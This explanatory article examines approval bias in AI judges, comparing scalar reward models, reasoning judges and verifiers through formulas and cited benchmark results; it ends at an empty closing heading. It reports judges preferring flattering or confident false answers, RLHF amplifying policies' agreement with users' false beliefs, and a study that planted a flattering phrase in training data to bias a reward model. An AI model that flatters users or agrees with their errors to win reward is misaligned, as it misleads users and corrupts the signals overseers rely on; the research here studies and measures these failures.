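# Do reasoning judges and generative verifiers resist approval bias?

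## What approval bias is and how the different judges work

Language models produce far more answers than people could grade, so developers leave much of the grading to other models, called judges. A judge scores an answer or picks the better of two. Researchers use judges to rank finished models on benchmarks. They also use them in reinforcement learning, where the judge's score is the reward and the model being trained, called the policy, learns to produce answers that score highly. Many judges learn to grade from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same question, labeled with the one a person liked better. People often like the correct answer better, but not always. Approval bias is a judge's tendency to score an answer by how much people would like it, rather than by whether it is correct, when the two differ.

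Suppose a user writes that humans use only ten percent of their brains and asks whether clever people use more. Answer A is "No. People use practically all of the brain, and damage to almost any part of it has effects." Answer B is "What a sharp question, and you're absolutely right! Humans undoubtedly use just ten percent, and the brightest of us unlock the rest." A is correct and plain, while B is false but pleasant to read, especially for someone who already believed the claim. If a judge picks B on a benchmark, the model that wrote B moves up the ranking. If the judge supplies the reward in training, the policy gets a higher reward for writing like B and will do it more often after many updates.

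B carries three cues that can win approval without making an answer more correct. The first is flattery or agreement, which the literature calls sycophancy. The second is a confident tone, or assertiveness. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a user who believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9. The sycophantic answer tells the user that this is absolutely correct, and the assertive answer puts "undoubtedly" in front of the same false claim. The third cue is a popular misconception, a false claim that many people hold and like to see confirmed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used such misconceptions to test reward models. These cues are not always faults, because some users who ask for agreement are right, and a firm "no" can serve a reader better than a hedge. They matter here when they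 move a judge's verdict away from the correct answer.

A bandwagon cue is closely related, but it appears in the judge's instructions rather than in the answers. It is a line stating that most people, say 90%, prefer answer B.

### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model, also called a discriminative judge or scalar preference model, reads a question with one answer and returns one number. Developers typically build it from a language model by replacing the text output with a single score. To turn two scores into a preference they use a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, which Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, write as

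$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores and $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 2.0, the difference is −0.8 and the probability that A is the preferred answer comes to about 31%. Only the gap counts, so scores of 101.2 and 102.0 would give the same result.

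Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer the person chose. If the person chose A, the loss in this example is about 1.17, and the next update raises A's score relative to B's. If the person chose B, the loss is about 0.37, and the update widens B's lead. Correctness affects training only through the person's choice. If 69% of raters pick the flattering answer, B, in pairs like this one, the average loss is lowest when B scores 0.8 above A, and a reward model that fits its data perfectly will learn that gap. Fitting the same labels more closely therefore doesn't remove approval bias.

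### Generative judges, with and without reasoning

A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict as text. It usually reads an instruction, the question and both answers at once, and ends with "A" or "B". Without reasoning, the verdict can be a single token, the unit of text that a model produces in one step, and the model's preference is simply the probability it puts on each letter. A reasoning judge writes a chain of thought first. Zhu and colleagues express the difference as a product. Let $x$ stand for the question and the two answers, $J$ for the written judgment with words $w_1, \dots, w_T$, and $v$ for the verdict:

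$$P(J, v \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid x, w_{<t}) \cdot P(v \mid x, J)$$

Each word the judge writes depends on the words before it, and the verdict depends on all of them, including the written reasoning $J$. Without $J$, the verdict's probability is $P(v \mid x)$, as for a judge that does not reason. The verdict can therefore change when the judge works out in writing that B's claim is false, or when it praises B's warmth.

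Judges vary widely in how much they write. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe earlier generative reward models as writing a few hundred tokens, and they trained theirs to write thousands. In one example, their judge compares two recipes for an Indonesian tofu dish. It first leans towards B because A's recipe breaks off early, then checks the ingredients and finds that only A includes the sweet soy sauce the dish normally calls for. The judge can give its preference as a choice of A or B, or as a number from −3 to 3 that also shows how strong the preference is.

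Training can reward a reasoning judge for matching preference labels rather than for finding the truth. Hong and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on long chains of thought whose verdicts agreed with the preference label. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the label and 0 for one that did not (the six-point version gave half credit for the right direction). *CAMEL* likewise rewards agreement with the label. These judges learn from the same kind of data as a scalar reward model, so if raters favoured the flattering answer, a chain of thought that ends by choosing that answer earns the full reward. Other reasoning judges are general-purpose models prompted to judge, with no preference labels for that particular task.

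Two studies try to isolate the effect of reasoning. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compare reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same family, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares the same model with its thinking mode on and off. This is a tighter comparison because models from the same family also differ in their training.

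Comparing scalar reward models with generative judges is less exact, because they read different inputs. A scalar reward model reads one answer at a time, so it has no first or second position to favour, and a note that most people prefer "Assistant B" refers to nothing in its input. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) left reward models out of their experiments in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* because five of their nine bias tests could not apply to them. They tested typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed option in a single pass and writes no text. One of these, Perplexity Decider, is the language model Qwen3.8-27B with a decision head in place of its text output. Typed decision models read both answers together, as generative judges do, but give no explanation, like reward models. This makes them useful for separating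 the effect of reading two answers side by side from the effect of writing about them.

### Verifiers

When a question has a known answer, a judge can decide whether a response is correct instead of how good it is. The simplest way is to compare the final answer with a reference using a fixed rule, but a rule can easily misclassify equivalent answers as different when they are written differently. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models on very long outputs, gives the examples of 27 cm against 0.27 m and 1/2 against "one half". It instead uses a generative verifier, a language model that receives the two answers and decides whether they mean the same. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes verifiers fine-tuned for this equivalence check from general-purpose models prompted to do it. Either kind may reason before giving a verdict. Some generative verifiers work without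 a reference and have to work out the correct answer themselves, which makes them similar to an ordinary reasoning judge.

In the brain example, if the verifier had a reference answer stating that people use practically the whole brain, it would only have to detect that B contradicts that answer. Flattery and a confident tone could still influence the verdict if the verifier read the full response, but less so if a program first extracted the final answer and passed on only that.

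An execution-grounded verifier bases its verdict on the result of running something. For a program, it usually runs unit tests, which call the code with given inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. For a formal proof, it can use a proof checker such as Lean to check the proof against a formal statement. In both cases, the output is a pass or a fail. Flattering comments in the code don't change how an interpreter runs it. But if a language model chooses which tool to call and interprets the result, the wording of the answer can affect both steps. This method can't check an answer to the brain question, because there is nothing to run.

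*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) is too generous in describing rewards from exact checks of this kind as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the policy. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that each kind of check typically errs in one direction. The errors of rule-based checkers are mostly rejections of correct answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one such checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Unit tests tend to let wrong programs through. When researchers expanded the tests of the coding benchmark HumanEval 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%. The survey also records exceptions, including a reward model that accepted only 2.0%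 of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Accepting a wrong answer is not in itself approval bias, though. A wrong program can pass a thin test suite because no test covers the case that breaks it, not because a judge found it appealing.

### Judgment error and judgment bias

A judge that picks the false answer may have made a judgment error, where it cannot tell which answer is right, or shown a judgment bias, where an irrelevant cue changes a verdict it would otherwise get right. Zhou and colleagues define these failures by separating the task-related quality of each answer, $Q$, from its irrelevant attributes, $Z$ (tone, length, formatting), and from the surrounding context, $C$. An ideal verdict depends only on $Q$. A judge commits an error if its estimate of $Q$ is wrong to begin with, and it is biased if its verdicts shift systematically when $Z$ or $C$ changes but $Q$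 does not.

One of their examples of an error is an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7, "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". A judge that prefers this to the correct answer has failed at arithmetic, and neutral rewording would not fix this. An earlier paper, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), counts such failures as bias. Its benchmark, CALM, includes "fallacy oversight", the overlooking of faulty reasoning, among twelve biases of language-model judges. The distinction between error and bias matters in practice because more knowledge or more careful working should reduce errors, but a judge that can work out the right answer can still favour the friendlier one.

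Flattery and tone fit the scheme because an experimenter can add "you're absolutely right" to an answer, or remove it, without changing the substantive claim. Misconceptions don't fit, because the ten-percent claim is the substance of answer B and can't be removed while holding $Q$ fixed. A judge that picks B may simply be making an error because it doesn't know the fact. But such errors lean towards approval, because people repeat the falsehood in the text models learn from, and raters may reward it when they label pairs. Asking the same model the question separately helps somewhat to distinguish ignorance from bias. If it answers correctly on its own but still picks B when judging, bias is a better explanation than ignorance. If it gives the ten-percent answer there too, the verdict alone cannot show whether the cause is missing knowledge or a learned preference for familiar claims.

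### Two ways of counting

To measure bias, researchers run a judge on a set of pairs of answers, add a cue and run it again. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right at first. When researchers add a flattering sentence to the wrong answer in every pair, 8 of the 80 right verdicts become wrong and 4 of the 20 wrong verdicts become right.

| | Right with the cue | Wrong with the cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
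| Right without the cue | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong without the cue | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The bias sensitivity rate, which Zhou and colleagues introduced with their benchmark JudgeBiasBench, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong. In this example it is 8 out of 80, or 10%, and lower is better. The robustness rate, from Ye and colleagues, is the share of all verdicts, right or wrong, that stay the same. Here 72 correct and 16 wrong verdicts out of 100 stay the same, which gives 88%, and higher is better.

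The robustness rate and the bias sensitivity rate can give quite different impressions of the same judge, because the robustness rate doesn't distinguish verdicts that change from wrong to right from those that change from right to wrong. When Wang and colleagues attached authoritative references to the wrong answers in one preference dataset, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 68% to 81%, with a robustness rate of 79%. Since each pair has only two possible verdicts, these figures imply that about 17% of all verdicts flipped from wrong to right and about 4% from right to wrong. The bias sensitivity rate is therefore only roughly 6%, even though the judge changed about a fifth of its verdicts.

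Chance also affects the robustness rate. Many judges occasionally change their verdict when given the same prompt twice, so Ye and colleagues also report a consistency rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is simply repeated. GPT-4o kept 79.1% of its verdicts under a bandwagon cue, but only 92.5% with no cue. Lukassen and colleagues subtract the robustness rate from the consistency rate and call the difference the excess, which is 13.4 points for GPT-4o. This correction can reverse a ranking. Their median typed decision model was more robust than the median 2026 language-model judge in eight of eleven tests when measured by the robustness rate, but in only three when measured by the excess. The bias sensitivity rate has no such correction, so some of the 8 flips in the table might have happened anyway.

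A judge's accuracy also depends on which answer carries the cue. A judge that penalizes flattery will do well when only wrong answers contain it and badly when a right answer does. Lukassen and colleagues found that invented citations raised the median typed decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81% when attached to the worse answer and lowered it to 41% when attached to the better one. If a test adds cues only to wrong answers, a low bias sensitivity rate may therefore come from a judge that ignores the cue or from one that penalizes it.

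JudgeBiasBench is also limited as a test of approval bias because it takes its pairs from a dataset of human preferences and counts a verdict as correct when it agrees with the human label. If the person who labelled a pair was swayed by a confident tone, a judge is marked correct for being swayed too and wrong for resisting. Both metrics measure how a newly added cue changes a verdict, so they miss approval bias that is already in the labels. Detecting that bias requires questions whose answers someone has checked independently of what raters liked.

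## Why writing out reasons might reduce approval bias, and why it might not

Writing out reasons might help because a preference label gives a scalar reward model so little information. The label on the brain pair records which answer someone chose, but not whether they chose it for its accuracy, warmth or length. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe an ideal judgment as a weighted sum over qualities such as factual accuracy and politeness, with weights that depend on the question. Accuracy should count for nearly everything in an answer about the brain, while politeness should count for more in a message to a friend who has lost a job. A scalar reward model has to infer these weights from patterns across its whole dataset. If most of the preferred answers are polite, the model can give politeness more weight everywhere, even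 when it is irrelevant to the question.

This argument slightly understates what scalar reward models can do. They also take the question as input, and could in principle learn that politeness matters less when the question is factual. A firmer difference is how much computation each judge can do. A scalar reward model produces its score in a single pass, and checking a calculation may take more steps than that allows. The score can then depend on features that are easier to detect than correctness, such as how detailed a solution looks.

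A reasoning judge can check answers in writing. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a judge reads two solutions to a geometry problem, works through the problem itself, gets 315, and rejects the solution that gives 363. They argue that judges that reason more briefly often miss a single false statement in an otherwise fluent answer.

A reasoning judge can also apply stated criteria. The prompt in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) lists instruction fidelity, helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and level of detail, and warns against bias from things such as the order and length of the answers. An ordinary scalar reward model has no place for such a warning. Given the brain pair, a reasoning judge could write that B compliments the user, that the compliment is no evidence for the ten-percent claim, and that the claim is false. Whether it learns to do this and then choose A depends on its training.

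### How developers train reasoning judges

Training usually has two stages, distillation and reinforcement learning. For distillation, Hong and colleagues had an existing reasoning model judge each preference pair several times, then trained the new judge to imitate the longest judgment whose verdict matched the label. This filter matters for approval bias because it discards every judgment that disagrees with the label, however good its facts. If the label on the brain pair favours B, the new judge learns only from a judgment that gives some reason to prefer B.

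In the second stage, the judge is trained on preference pairs, commonly with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of judgments for the same pair and compares their rewards. Suppose the label favours B, and of eight judgments five choose B and three choose A. With a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.625. GRPO subtracts that average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each judgment for B gets about +0.72 and each judgment for A about −1.21. The update makes the words in the judgments for B more likely and the words in the judgments for A less likely. It applies the same number to every word in a judgment, so a correct sentence about the brain becomes less likely if it appeared in a judgment that chose A.

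*Reward Reasoning Model* skips collecting judgments to imitate. It starts from models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1, and gives correct verdicts a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1. After GRPO rescales the rewards, this has the same effect as using 1 and 0. For comparison, its developers also trained a judge on the same data to answer without reasoning.

### The same labels favour the same answer

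Suppose annotators see many pairs like the brain example and choose the true answer over the flattering false one 45% of the time. A scalar reward model that fits these labels perfectly gives the true answer a 45% chance of being preferred, so it scores the true answer about 0.20 lower than the flattering one ($\ln(0.45/0.55) \approx -0.20$).

Now train a reasoning judge on the same labels, with a reward of 1 for a match. If it chooses the flattering answer with probability $q$, its expected reward is

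$$0.55q + 0.45(1 - q) = 0.45 + 0.10q$$

Always choosing flattery earns 0.55 on average and always choosing the truth earns 0.45, so the best value of $q$ is 1. This holds even if the judge writes an argument instead of a number and correctly concludes that the flattering answer is false. Reasoning can even help the judge match the label, because the judge can use its chain of thought to work out what raters would like.

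The scalar model's small gap shows that raters were nearly split, but training rewards the reasoning judge for matching labels, which moves it towards choosing flattery every time and, in this respect, further from the truth. If 55% of annotators chose the truth, the same reward would help, because the judge would learn to choose the truth every time. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) found a related loss of information in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* Across 60 experimental setups, reasoning of the kind that models learn from verifiable rewards made them worse at predicting how annotators disagreed, while plain chain-of-thought prompting helped models trained on human feedback. The study varied the style of reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

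Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, object to treating a human preference as a verifiable answer. Their judge writes a separate chain of thought about each of two answers, then scores each by the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked a question such as "Is this response good?". They train the judge so that each answer's share of the combined score matches how often people preferred it. If people preferred the true answer 45% of the time, scores of 0.36 for the true answer and 0.44 for the flattering one would fit exactly, because 0.36 is 45% of their sum. This method keeps the near-even split that a reward of 1 or 0 loses, but the flattering answer still scores higher.

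### From biased labels to a policy that agrees too much

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, follow the bias one step further, into the policy (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They consider questions in which the user signals a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Training raises the policy's expected reward but penalizes it for moving away from the model it started from. The exact solution is

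$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards reward. The share of agreeing answers rises exactly when agreement and $e^{\beta r}$ have a positive covariance under the starting model. When $\beta$ is small, this comes down to whether agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections.

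If raters prefer the correction in 45% of comparisons, answers that agree with the false belief score 0.20 higher than corrections. Training can turn this slight preference into a strong one. Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief half the time, all agreeing answers have the same score, and all corrections have the same lower score. If a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimization for the score, the trained policy agrees 55% of the time at $\beta = 1$, about 73% at $\beta = 5$, and about 88% at $\beta = 10$.

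Shapira and colleagues connect the average reward gap to the labels by taking every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, computing the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, and averaging the results. If the Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the gap. The gap can therefore be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are each preferred to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth, perhaps a grossly fawning one, is preferred only 1% of the time. Raters still prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average.

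The result assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model that can represent any scores, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. If Bradley-Terry doesn't fit the preferences, the reward gap and the average log-odds can have opposite signs. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the average log-odds is +0.316 and the reward gap is −0.066. Under strong optimization, a few answers with very high rewards can also outweigh the average.

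Shapira and colleagues used three public scalar reward models to score, for each question, 64 answers that agreed with a false belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The two groups were produced with different instructions and weren't controlled for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect style. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the false belief rose with the number of samples on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and fell on the others.

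The theorem about the policy holds for any reward, including one from a reasoning judge. If a judge scores agreement higher because it counts the answer's warmth as a merit in its chain of thought, it would push the policy the same way as a scalar model with the same scores. If the reward directly tracks correctness, as a unit test or proof checker should, a bias towards agreement would instead point to a mistake in the check's specification.

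The reason raters would lean towards agreement is less certain. They may find an agreeing answer more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters lean most strongly towards agreement when they label answers to questions they wrote themselves, but don't test this.

### When the labels don't settle the verdict

Actual training often stops well short of the optimum in the 45% example. Hong and colleagues used only about 6,000 training examples, and GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. GRPO also learns only from differences in reward within a group of judgments. If the starting model identifies the ten-percent claim as false and chooses A in all eight judgments, they all receive the same reward. Subtracting the average leaves zero, so the pair has no effect on the verdict even if its label favours B.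 The same pair would affect a scalar reward model, because the Bradley-Terry loss is large when the model gives the labelled preference a low probability. This difference helps a reasoning judge that starts out with the right answer, but it also makes a judge that starts out always choosing flattery equally hard to correct.

What a model learned in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, can also survive in scalar reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama by having each score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while Llama-based models gave more weight to words about individual achievement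 and freedom. The difference was already present in the pretrained models, and it persisted when the researchers trained new reward models from both on identical data. Two judges trained on the same labels can therefore differ because they started from different pretrained models, and a preference for agreement can be inherited in the same way. The study measured values, not truthfulness, so it doesn't show that factual knowledge survives preference training.

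Developers can also change the labels. For part of its data, *Reward Reasoning Model* takes questions with known answers, samples several responses and uses a rule-based checker to find one correct and one incorrect response. For such a pair the 45% becomes 100%, apart from the checker's mistakes, and a judge gets the full reward by choosing the correct response. About 180,000 of the 420,000 training pairs came from such sources. But the developers sampled preference data far more heavily when training the larger judge, so checked pairs made up only about an eighth of its mixture, and the reported mixture for the smaller judge includes none. Checked labels would improve a scalar reward model's incentives in the same way, but a reasoning judge may have an advantage because it can work through the problem to tell which response is correct.

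### Right verdicts with unsound reasons

Even a correct label is a weak check on a judge's reasoning, because a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing. Labels are a stronger check in mathematics problems with many possible answers, where bad working rarely leads to the right one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measures how often judges reach correct verdicts through flawed reasoning, using preference pairs for which human annotators had written down their reasons. A language model compared those reasons with each judge's critique, the part of its output that explains the choice. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge. A critique counted as flawed if it was too unlike the human reasons, so the figures may include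 some sound reasons that the annotator didn't mention.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give an example that comes close to approval bias. A user wants short ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both pick answer B, as the human expert did. o3 rejects A because it exceeds the limit and never names the product. o3-mini prefers B because its heading says "Under 100 Characters", its emojis add appeal, and its options are clearly labelled. o3-mini accepts B's claim about its own length without counting, so a false claim in the same heading could have been credited too. A reward based only on the verdict would not have discouraged o3-mini from skipping the check.

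Both teams respond by rewarding the reasons as well. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons match the human ones. That match declined under verdict-only training but rose from 25% to 37% with the combined reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* adds a bonus for critiques that match human ones. Without the bonus, critiques relied on words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "engaging". Words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" became more common when it was added. The bonus raised accuracy modestly. The paper reports an average of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without, but its seven benchmark scores with the bonus average 63.4%.

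These rewards make guessing harder, but they still depend on what the rater chose and why. Neither method rewards reasons when the verdict disagrees with the label. If a rater chose B in the brain example and wrote that it was warm and encouraging, a judgment that corrects the myth and picks A gets no reward, while one that picks B for its warmth gets the full reward.

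## Scalar reward models and generative judges compared on the same altered answers

Scalar reward models, which score answers without written reasoning, are the baseline for measuring any benefit from that reasoning. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them: four near the top of the field and an older, weaker one based on the language model DeBERTa. The questions came from four datasets with known answers, covering school mathematics, academic subjects and general knowledge, so the wrong answers in these tests are false, not just disliked by raters.

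### When the user suggests a wrong answer

To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only the questions on which a reward model already gave its highest score to the right option. They then added "I think the answer is..." and one of the options to the user's message, and had the model score the options again.

| Reward model | Prefers the wrong answer the user suggests | Prefers the right answer the user suggests |
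|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The last column is a control, because any extra sentence can disturb a model's scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, from the Allen Institute for AI, almost never leaves the right answer when the user suggests it, so its 58.3% is mostly deference. DeBERTa leaves the right answer about 40% of the time even when the user suggests it, so much of its 63.3% is probably instability. Four of the five models switched to the user's wrong answer most often on school mathematics. The Allen Institute's model did so on 75.6% of those questions, all of which it had got right without the suggestion.

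The test for overconfidence compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". Scoring the direct version higher is reasonable when the answer is right, but Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B also did so in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset, when both versions gave the same wrong answer. Hedging the right answer while leaving the wrong one direct lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average across the five models. On school mathematics, the Skywork model scored the hedged right answer higher only 26.5% of the time.

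Fein and colleagues could remove most of this penalty without retraining. They collected the model's internal activations, the vector of numbers from which it computes the score, for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents hedging. For each new answer they subtracted the part of the activation $h$ that lies along that direction:

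$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The model then computes its score from $h'$. The average hedging penalty fell from 23.1 points to 1.8 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and ended within four points of zero for every model, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at about 70%. On academic questions, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B originally preferred the direct wording of the right answer 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer and 98.6% when it couldn't. After the correction, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The model's activations held some information about whether it could identify the right answer, but the preference for confidence had hidden this information, which barely affected the original scores.

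The same method did not fix sycophancy. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, removing the direction for agreement cut the rate at which Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B adopted users' wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut the rate at which the model adopted right suggestions, on questions it got wrong by itself, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the Allen Institute's model on school mathematics, the correction made both problems worse. These results would make sense if agreement is partly useful evidence, since a user who offers an answer may know it. Telling good suggestions from bad ones requires checking them, which a reasoning judge should be better at. Fein and colleagues did not run generative judges on these questions, so their results can't show whether it is.

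### Planting a flattering phrase in the training data

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, gave a scalar model a preference for agreement on purpose. They took HelpSteer3, a large dataset of human preferences, and put "Yes, you are right." in front of some of the answers. They varied how much of the data carried the phrase and how often it sat on the preferred answer. After training a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they measured its accuracy on clean pairs and on pairs where the rejected answer began with the phrase. With the phrase in 80% of the training data, the standard model scored as follows:

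| How often the phrase was on the preferred answer in training | Accuracy on clean pairs | Accuracy with the phrase on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% |

The model learned whichever association the labels contained. When the phrase usually came with the preferred answer, the model treated it as a reason to prefer an answer, even a worse one. Accuracy rose when the phrase usually came with the rejected answer, because the model learned to reject answers that contained it. When the phrase was in only 20% of the data, and on the preferred answer 70% of the time, accuracy dropped by about two points.

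Li and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained a small classifier to identify which answer has the phrase from the reward model's activations, while training the reward model to make this harder. In the setting shown in the table's last row, the treated model scored 87.2% on clean pairs and 86.2% on altered ones, so the phrase had little effect. In another setting, the phrase appeared in 40% of the training data, usually on the rejected answer. Adding it to the worse answer at test time raised the treated model's accuracy from 87.4% to 93.9%, and the standard model's only from 86.0% to 88.9%. Accuracy would have stayed about the same if the phrase had no effect, so the treated model seems to have penalized answers that contained it. It would probably do badly on questions where the user is right.

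### JudgeBiasBench

Zhou and colleagues ran the same test on 7 scalar reward models and 11 generative judges. Seven of the judges were general-purpose models prompted to judge, and four had extra training for judging. For each of twelve biases, the researchers drew 500 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3. For seven biases of style, including sycophancy, assertiveness and authority, Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both answers in each pair. It removed the cue from the answer people had preferred, added it to the other, and was told to change as little else as possible. One authority cue, for example, was a made-up reference to volume 4 of a "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy" in support of the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9.

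Rewriting can change which answer in a pair is better, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the rewritten answers and dropped any pair where it no longer chose the answer people had preferred. This left 295 pairs for sycophancy, 351 for assertiveness and 380 for authority. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that 95% contained the cue and 97% kept the same order of quality. Among the sycophancy pairs, they found the cue in only 13 of 16. If that holds for the whole set, almost a fifth of the sycophancy pairs contain no clear sycophancy, and every judge's rate is somewhat too low.

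The table gives bias sensitivity rates for ten of the judges, where lower is better. The last column averages the rates for the nine biases that apply to both kinds of judge, weighted by the number of pairs.

| Judge | Type | Sycophancy | Assertiveness | Authority | Nine shared biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generative, reasoning | 8.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Generative, reasoning | 9.2% | 11.6% | 10.6% | 12.0% |
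| o4-mini | Generative, reasoning | 14.8% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 14.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Generative | 11.9% | 9.0% | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Generative | 26.9% | 17.7% | 12.9% | 20.8% |
| Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | Generative, trained to judge | 30.0% | 43.8% | 21.6% | 27.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 10.5% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 11.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 13.7% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 11.4% |
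| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | 13.6% | 21.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 19.8% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 23.3% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the lowest rate in every column, but the two Skywork-Reward-V2 models are close behind on assertiveness and authority, where both have lower rates than DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. On sycophancy, they fall between those two. The samples are too small to rank the best models on sycophancy with much confidence. Claude changed about 21 of 261 verdicts (8.1%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 12%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B changed about 34 of 249, which gives an interval of roughly 10% to 18%.

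The scalar models differ from each other far more than the best of them differ from the reasoning judges. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 are the same size, belong to the same model family and are about equally accurate on the unaltered pairs (83.0% and 83.1%), but RM-RB2 is twice as sensitive to the cues. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the V2 series' larger and more carefully filtered preference data. This is plausible because the earlier Skywork model, v0.2, is also based on Llama 3.1 8B and has a rate of 20.6%, but the two versions may differ in more than their data.

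Zhou and colleagues also conclude that strong reasoning makes generative judges less biased, but their results support this only in part. Reasoning appears to help most with two problems that scalar models don't have, which arise because a generative judge reads both answers in one prompt. On the nine shared biases, Kimi-K2-Instruct, which does not write long chains of thought before answering, has a lower rate than DeepSeek-R1 or o4-mini. But a bandwagon cue overturned 22.6% of Kimi's correct verdicts, against 19.5% for Claude, 15.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 8.8% for o4-mini, and moving the preferred answer from first to second place overturned 25.4%, against less than 10% for each of the three reasoning judges.

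### How far to trust the comparison

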